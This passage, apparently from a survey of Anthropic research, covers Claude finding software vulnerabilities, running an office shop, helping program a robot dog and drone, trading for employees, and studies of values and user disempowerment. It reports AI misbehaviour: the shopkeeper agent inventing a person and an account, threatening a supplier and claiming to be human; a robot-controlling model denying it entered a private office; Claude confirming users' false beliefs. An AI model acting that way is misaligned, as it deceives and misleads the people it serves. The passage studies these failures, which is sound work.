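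Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported the first results. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The better model may not explain the whole increase, since the amount of searching may also have differed.

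Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report gives a later, self-reported total of more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Most were probably in partners' software, since Claude had rated only about 27% of its open-source findings as high or critical in May, and the whole open-source list had fewer than 38,000 entries by November. Maintainers had by then patched 629 open-source flaws of all severities. Anthropic's public count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own code, so it cannot show how many of the 33,000 remain unpatched.

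Access has widened since the spring. In August Anthropic began using the newer Claude Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code. Customers receive the findings but cannot use the model directly, according to SecurityWeek, and a person must approve each patch, according to TNW (2026). In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to its strongest models for security professionals who qualify.

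### How a flaw gets repaired

A person who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maintainers before telling anyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Anthropic published its own rules, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, before the merger. They cover open-source software, as well as private software whose owner has authorised the search. For open-source projects, the process normally has five steps:

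1. **Find.** Claude searches the code and lists anything that looks like a flaw as a candidate.
2. **Confirm.** One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Tell the maintainer.** The maintainer receives a private report explaining the flaw.
4. **Patch.** The maintainer writes a repair and releases it.
5. **Publish.** Anthropic reveals the details 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if the maintainer finishes sooner.

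The delay before publication gives users time to install the fix. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against anyone who has not updated. In June 2026, Anthropic published tests of how much language models speed up these attacks.

Anthropic reports its progress on a public dashboard that it started in May and updates in place. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, records some of the first figures. Comparing these with the May update shows how the numbers have changed.

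| Open-source flaws found by Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The first delay comes at the second step, outside review. By November, according to Anthropic (2026), the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the others. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

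Patching was even slower. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to send fewer reports because they needed more time. Fixing one serious flaw took two weeks on average, and maintainers were also dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Companies with their own programmers could patch faster. Claude Security's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

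Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of open-source patches in May: many reports were recent, its count missed some patches that maintainers released unannounced, and maintainers had too much to do. The first explanation is much weaker now, because the May reports were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch, though the true share could be lower because the May total might have included duplicates.

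The security company VulnCheck expected other researchers to rediscover many of the flaws, and worried about how many of them attackers would find and use before Anthropic reported them.

### What outsiders can check

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of its description of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a code calculated from a document. Any change to the document produces a different code, and nobody can recover the text from the code. When Anthropic reveals the finding, readers can calculate the hash again and confirm that the description has not changed. Anthropic's list of hashes had 7,349 entries in early November.

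A published hash makes it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was real or serious. The first date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared.

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms agreed less often with Claude's severity ratings. Of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that reviewers had checked by May, 62.4% kept one of those ratings and another 28% were real but less serious.

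VulnCheck did its own check using the published list and questioned how reliable Claude's ratings were. One set of findings it described included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. A maintainer also has to consider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which is hard to judge from outside the project.

Anthropic lowered three of the dashboard's totals in November, including the number of reports to maintainers, mainly because many of the reported findings were duplicates. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the duplicates meant that maintainers had received many reports about the same flaws when they already had too many to deal with.

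### OSS Scanner

On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans the projects of maintainers who opt in and sends them the results without waiting for human review. At the time, the team had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to review only about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard listed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

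The service is free, and maintainers have to sign up for it. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service accepts established projects that matter for infrastructure or users' security. Selection depends on factors such as how many people use the software and whether it handles data from untrusted sources. New projects do not usually qualify.

OSS Scanner speeds up the third step by leaving the second, separating real flaws from false alarms, to the maintainers. Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It therefore does little for overworked volunteers, although the outside firms may have more time for other projects once some have enrolled.

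In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund pays out in Claude credits, which can cover AI-written patches but can't pay the people who have to review them.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. In October the team tried formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. This normally takes experts years, so few projects can do it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the team and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

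The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can miss a flaw that only an unusual input would trigger, whereas a proof can cover every possible input up to a certain size. Fuzzing missed such a flaw in FFmpeg for years.

According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that the compiled program, the version a computer runs, would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. It wrote the proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026), far more than any person could read.

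Some proofs were impossible at first because the program contained an error. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared repairs for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs caused the library to write past the end of an area of memory. The dashboard lists it as a medium-severity vulnerability.

The proofs guarantee less than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they cover 239 particular test programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other types of processor. The proofs also show only that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program could do so and still accept the wrong password. In a separate experiment, Claude proved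 that a data compression program in Linux follows its published specification, which is a stronger guarantee.

The project came seven months after the merger, but three of the five people who wrote the Firefox study, Evyatar Ben Asher, Keane Lucas and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the proofs.

### GLM-5.3 and models that anyone can download

Project Glasswing could only work while attackers had no model like Mythos. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had come close to American models. Z.ai planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could run it on their own computers.

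The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasted this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about downloadable models of this kind.

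Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't change the safeguards on other people's copies or block users, as it can on its own service. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. Z.ai accepted that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

It still presented the release as good for defenders, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, much as Anthropic did two months later. The earlier GLM-5.2 had already helped one defender. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models, which were meant to stop attackers, had also stopped those models from helping with the investigation.

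GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Glasswing began. That was enough time for large companies to repair a lot of their own code, but thousands of open-source flaws on Anthropic's list still had no known patch in November. The head start therefore helped Glasswing's partners more than it helped the volunteers whose software many of them use.

### Defence and publicity

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He accused journalists of repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found the May figures suspicious because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details.

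Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and the hashes now give outsiders a partial check. Its first agreements with partners required them to keep their findings confidential, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported in May that they could now publish them.

Schneier's claim about the model is harder to accept. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a significant improvement on every existing model. Anthropic published these results in its update too, but AISI and XBOW did their own testing. The results measure the model's ability to carry out attacks more than its ability to find flaws, so they do not fully rebut his claim.

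His case on publicity is stronger. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, yet its announcements usually start with how many flaws Claude has found. Most of its financial support is credits for its own product, which presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value and introduce possible customers to Claude. After the free period, Glasswing partners pay for Mythos Preview. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

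Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone, although scarcity can make a model more attractive. It also showed how few flaws maintainers had patched, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do. Publishing the research probably did not alert many attackers to what AI could do, since the spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 already knew.

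The benefit to defenders is clearest where others have confirmed it, as Mozilla did with Firefox, and much less certain for the 33,000 flaws in the Public Benefit Report. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Such a body would have no model to sell, and it could count repairs in partners' private code as well as in open-source projects.

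## Frontier Red Team: Claude runs a shop and helps program a robot dog

The Frontier Red Team's blog also covered autonomous systems, here meaning AI models that act for long periods with little human supervision. In 2025 the team put Claude in charge of a small shop and had Anthropic employees program a robot dog. Hacking challenges and biology questions usually have a correct answer and end within hours or days, so they couldn't test how Claude handles a shop that stays open for weeks, with customers who argue and bad decisions that can keep costing money. Societal Impacts has measured how much autonomy people give Claude in ordinary use, but in an experiment the researchers can choose the job and see every step.

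Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave two security reasons for having Claude run a shop. Criminals could finance their activities with a model that earns money, and a more capable model might one day acquire resources without human oversight. Anthropic also wanted to know how close AI was to doing a manager's job.

### A month of shopkeeping

Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models. It had already built Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. In the spring of 2025 the two companies ran a version of the test with real goods for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

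Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions omit the starting balance. Claudius chose what to sell, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its working memory. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The company also acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius.

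The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of tungsten cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of the metal, which is very dense, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius started taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items" and quoted prices without checking what the items cost. It also gave one cube away.

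Claudius also failed to learn from some of its mistakes. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would stop the codes, but offered them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

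Claude did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

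Claudius eventually used the date, 1 April, as an explanation. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It then went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say what had set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. It noted that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been communicating through Slack when its instructions mentioned email.

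Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and models could probably fix most of the failures, so AI middle managers were plausible before long. The evidence for that forecast was weak, because Anthropic had tested one model in one shop, with customers who enjoyed making it misbehave, and had no human shopkeeper for comparison. The experiment revealed kinds of failure but showed little about how often they would happen in an ordinary business.

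### The shop's second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported what happened after the two companies kept the shop's purpose but changed almost everything else. The shop now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to approve its purchases. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

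Two more agents joined Claudius. Seymour Cash, another copy of the model, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. It now had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius's promises were more realistic. Clothius also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, particularly after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them.

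The chief executive was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full price of an item. Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remainder by about $64. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thought Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is a general problem with using one copy of a model to supervise another.

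It is hard to know how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and no two periods differed in only one respect. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

The agents remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds. Cash cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's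 organisers had to step in.

Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal run both versions of the shop in their newsroom, where Anthropic did not control the customers. The reporters found several ways to get free goods. This was the closest thing to an outside check, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion that the agents were capable but far from robust.

Other businesses soon went further. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traced AI-run stores and cafés to the office shop. In August 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Claude was managing employees at a San Francisco store and had dismissed one of them. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had told the story of the $10-an-hour security officer as an example of what could go wrong.

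### Project Fetch

Claudius depended on people to move its goods. In August 2025 the red team tested whether Claude could help people control a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), published that November, describes an uplift trial like the ones the red team ran in biology. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers with little robotics experience worked in two randomly assigned teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

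The work had three stages. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser), and write a program to steer it. In the last stage, the robot had to find the ball and bring it back without a person directing it.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, because there were several ways to connect and some of the advice online was wrong. The other team gave up on the easiest method too early, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Without the hint, the gap would probably have been wider.

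The team without Claude wrote its steering program and worked out the robot's position sooner, but its program was harder to use because the operator saw only occasional still images from the robot's camera. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot in time.

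The members of each team worked together, so the experiment compared only two teams, and one unusually good programmer could have changed the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic acknowledged that losing it probably disoriented the team that had to work without it, and that people less used to AI would show a smaller difference. The trial shows that four people without robotics training could get this far in a day with Claude's help, but it doesn't show that Claude generally halves the time such work takes.

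The team repeated the test in 2026 with no human programmers. Claude Opus 4.1, which had helped in 2025, had been unable to connect to the robot by itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same job three times. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each command.

| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
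|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that everyone completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks, including one that only one team completed | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | no | no | no |

The difference between Opus 4.7 and the human teams is so large that the small sample matters much less here. The three attempts also took similar amounts of time. But Opus 4.7 did not solve the hardest part. It could position the robot behind the ball, but could not correct the robot's movements well enough to push the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience did program this successfully. Ilie and colleagues thought that current models could too, given more time and better tools. They added that Anthropic had made no special effort to train Claude for robotics.

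Robots can still be expensive to use even when programming them is fast. Anthropic's economists later built an index of how well robots can do the tasks in American jobs. According to Anthropic, they estimated that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of them.

### Agents that trade for people

The economists also took up the idea behind the shop. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and every agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of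 snowboard he already owned.

The researchers secretly ran three more versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's agent and $2.45 less when it was the buyer's. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices.

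Anthropic claimed that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, and they rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily arise by chance, but the group is also too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The price differences are better established than the claim that people did not notice them.

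A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. To test how well the agents could predict their owners' preferences, the researchers had each person rank ten books. The agents put 61% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concluded that missing information about people's tastes limited the market more than poor trading did. The researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

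The bylines and labels show that this work involved more than one team. Project Vend and the first Fetch report are labeled both Policy and Frontier Red Team, which was part of the policy division at the time. The second Fetch report, published after the merger, is labeled only Frontier Red Team. Anthropic listed Project Deal among its economic research, and Project Swap is labeled Economics. Kevin Troy, who co-wrote the second Fetch report, also co-wrote Project Deal with McCrory, the head of economics, and Keir Bradwell, who had helped run one of the Vend shops. The Deal market took place in December 2025, so people from the Frontier Red Team and the economics team were probably working together before the Institute existed. The Institute's research agenda later included questions about agents.

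### Project Pilot

The Frontier Red Team meanwhile moved from robot dogs to drones. Fetching a beach ball was neither very useful nor very worrying, so Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether a model could fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph and follow them. Rescuers could use this ability to find missing people, and others could use it for illegal surveillance.

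Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and turned them into a simulated test called Drone-Bench. A model must build a map of the office from video, locate the drone on that map, fly between rooms, detect the person and follow them. For each part, the standard to beat was a program Andon Labs' staff had written with the help of AI coding agents. The company tested 15 models from three developers and did not give Anthropic access to the test, so Anthropic could not train Claude on it.

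Claude Fable 5 did best. It met the standard at least once on every part except building the map, where it reached about 47% of the standard. Its average result met the standard on only three of the five parts. With a real drone, it detected and followed a person better than Andon Labs' own program, but it could not fly between rooms because of errors in its map. In one flight it mistook a wall for a doorway. The drone flew slowly, and the tests used a single office with few people, so they provide little evidence about crowds or outdoor surveillance.

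Anthropic and Andon Labs expected that once models became reliable enough, companies would start to see human supervision as a cost. Research from outside the Institute suggests treating it that way would be risky. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compared how five Claude models handled everyday situations in writing and when controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not predict how often a household robot would do the same.

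## Societal Impacts: measuring how people use Claude from their conversations

Societal Impacts mostly studies what people choose to do with Claude, whereas the office shop and the robot tests put Claude in situations that researchers had designed. Since 2024, the team has worked mostly by sorting and counting people's conversations with Claude. Before that, it relied on experiments.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

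The early papers are now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic replaced the models they describe long ago. In 2022, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues paid online workers to provoke language models into harmful answers. Larger models were harder to provoke than smaller ones only if they had been trained on human feedback. In 2023, a study led by Durmus compared a model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in many countries. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

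Later that year, the team asked Claude 2 to make imaginary decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differed only in age, race or gender. Without special instructions, Claude sometimes favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. In 2024 the team measured how much written arguments changed readers' minds, and found no statistically significant difference between those written by Claude 3 Opus and those written by people.

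None of these experiments showed what people really used Claude for, and nobody could read millions of private conversations to find out.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the team's solution, a tool that has Claude read the conversations instead. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, according to a note added to the blog post that accompanied the paper (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024). Most of the research below appeared under the old name.

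For research, Clio works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts answers with similar numbers into groups, called clusters.
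3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts, since a rare topic could point to a particular person.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and move down to thousands of narrow ones. The analyst cannot see the conversations themselves. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

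To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, such as cooking or tax, but weaker evidence that it can make the harder judgements in later studies, such as whether a user is emotionally vulnerable. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information.

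The first large run covered a million conversations. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the letter r in "strawberry". Anthropic's economists now use the same tool for the Economic Index.

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with weaker privacy protections. For this purpose it skips the fourth and fifth steps, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In 2024 this use of Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had been mistaking job-seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters for harmful content.

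### The values in Claude's answers

When someone asks Claude whether to take a new job, almost any useful answer favours some values over others. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio to identify 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed across 700,000 conversations. They counted a value when Claude stated it or its answer clearly demonstrated it. Many of the values were practical or concerned knowledge and accuracy. Claude typically supported values that benefit other people and resisted ones such as "moral nihilism".

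Comparing models on a list of more than 3,000 values is hard, so Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduced the list to four scales. The researchers first merged similar values by hand, which left 339. They then took 309,815 conversations in which someone gave Claude a subjective task, with equal numbers from three models and 20 languages. The Decoder reported that the sample came from two weeks in May.

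Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, and the researchers used a statistical method to find values that tended to appear together. Warm answers, for example, were often encouraging but less often rigorous, so warmth and rigour became opposite ends of one scale. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, so that a model would not look warm merely because its users wanted comfort.

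| Scale | Models closest to each end | Languages closest to each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Arabic to English |
| Warmth to rigour | Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Hindi and Arabic to English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4.6 | English to Arabic |
| Candour to execution | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 | Dutch to Indonesian |

The differences between models are real but small. On the deference–caution scale, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 60% of the time. The four scales together account for just 15% of the variation between conversations.

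Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the results matched what its staff and users already thought of the models. This is a fairly weak check, because those impressions are informal and some came from Anthropic's own launch material.

The differences between languages could matter more to users. Anthropic gave the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is. The company did not know whether uneven training data caused the differences, or how many of them were desirable, given that politeness also varies between languages. Another possible cause is that Claude, which did the marking in all 20 languages, recognises warmth more readily in some than in others.

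The study came out four months after the merger. Its authors included Troy, who had worked on Project Deal, and Botvinick, the Institute's rule-of-law lead.

### Conversations that could mislead or take over

Claude may express a value without affecting the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might have too much influence over the user. Two of the four authors worked outside Anthropic, one of them David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto.

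They called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI model might wrongly persuade them that the land is scrub, press them to put jobs above nature when they otherwise wouldn't, or write a letter to the council that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation does not make a driver disempowered.

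A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as routine technical questions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four risk factors: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Claude then summarised the behaviour it found, and Clio's usual process grouped the summaries.

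| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that did not fit their values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort actions was rarer, at about 1 in 6,000 conversations, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

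In some of the severe cases, according to the summaries, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest and sent what it wrote. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". Claude rarely invented the false beliefs and more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought.

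The study looked for harm and did not measure benefit, so it does not establish Anthropic's claim that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The exact rates are uncertain. In tests, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The cases are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,100 conversations, and a false alarm in one of every 2,000 conversations would add about 750 by mistake. The rates could also be understated, because the small model's first pass wrongly discarded slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. People also act on bad advice without coming back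 to tell Claude, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

The researchers wanted to find conversations in which users treated Claude as their master or mentor, but the ratings also wrongly included many in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential grew over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not say why. Users might have become more willing to confide in Claude. Fewer people may also have complained about simple mistakes as the models improved, which would have left a larger share of personal conversations.

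Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, even where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only where users had acted or made a judgement against their own values, and those users often expressed regret. These ratings are the most worrying result for Anthropic, which trains its models partly on human feedback.

To see whether training would make this worse, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering answers and had the model choose among as many as 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training with it would probably not have made the problem much worse, but would not have fixed it either.

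### How much people let Claude do alone

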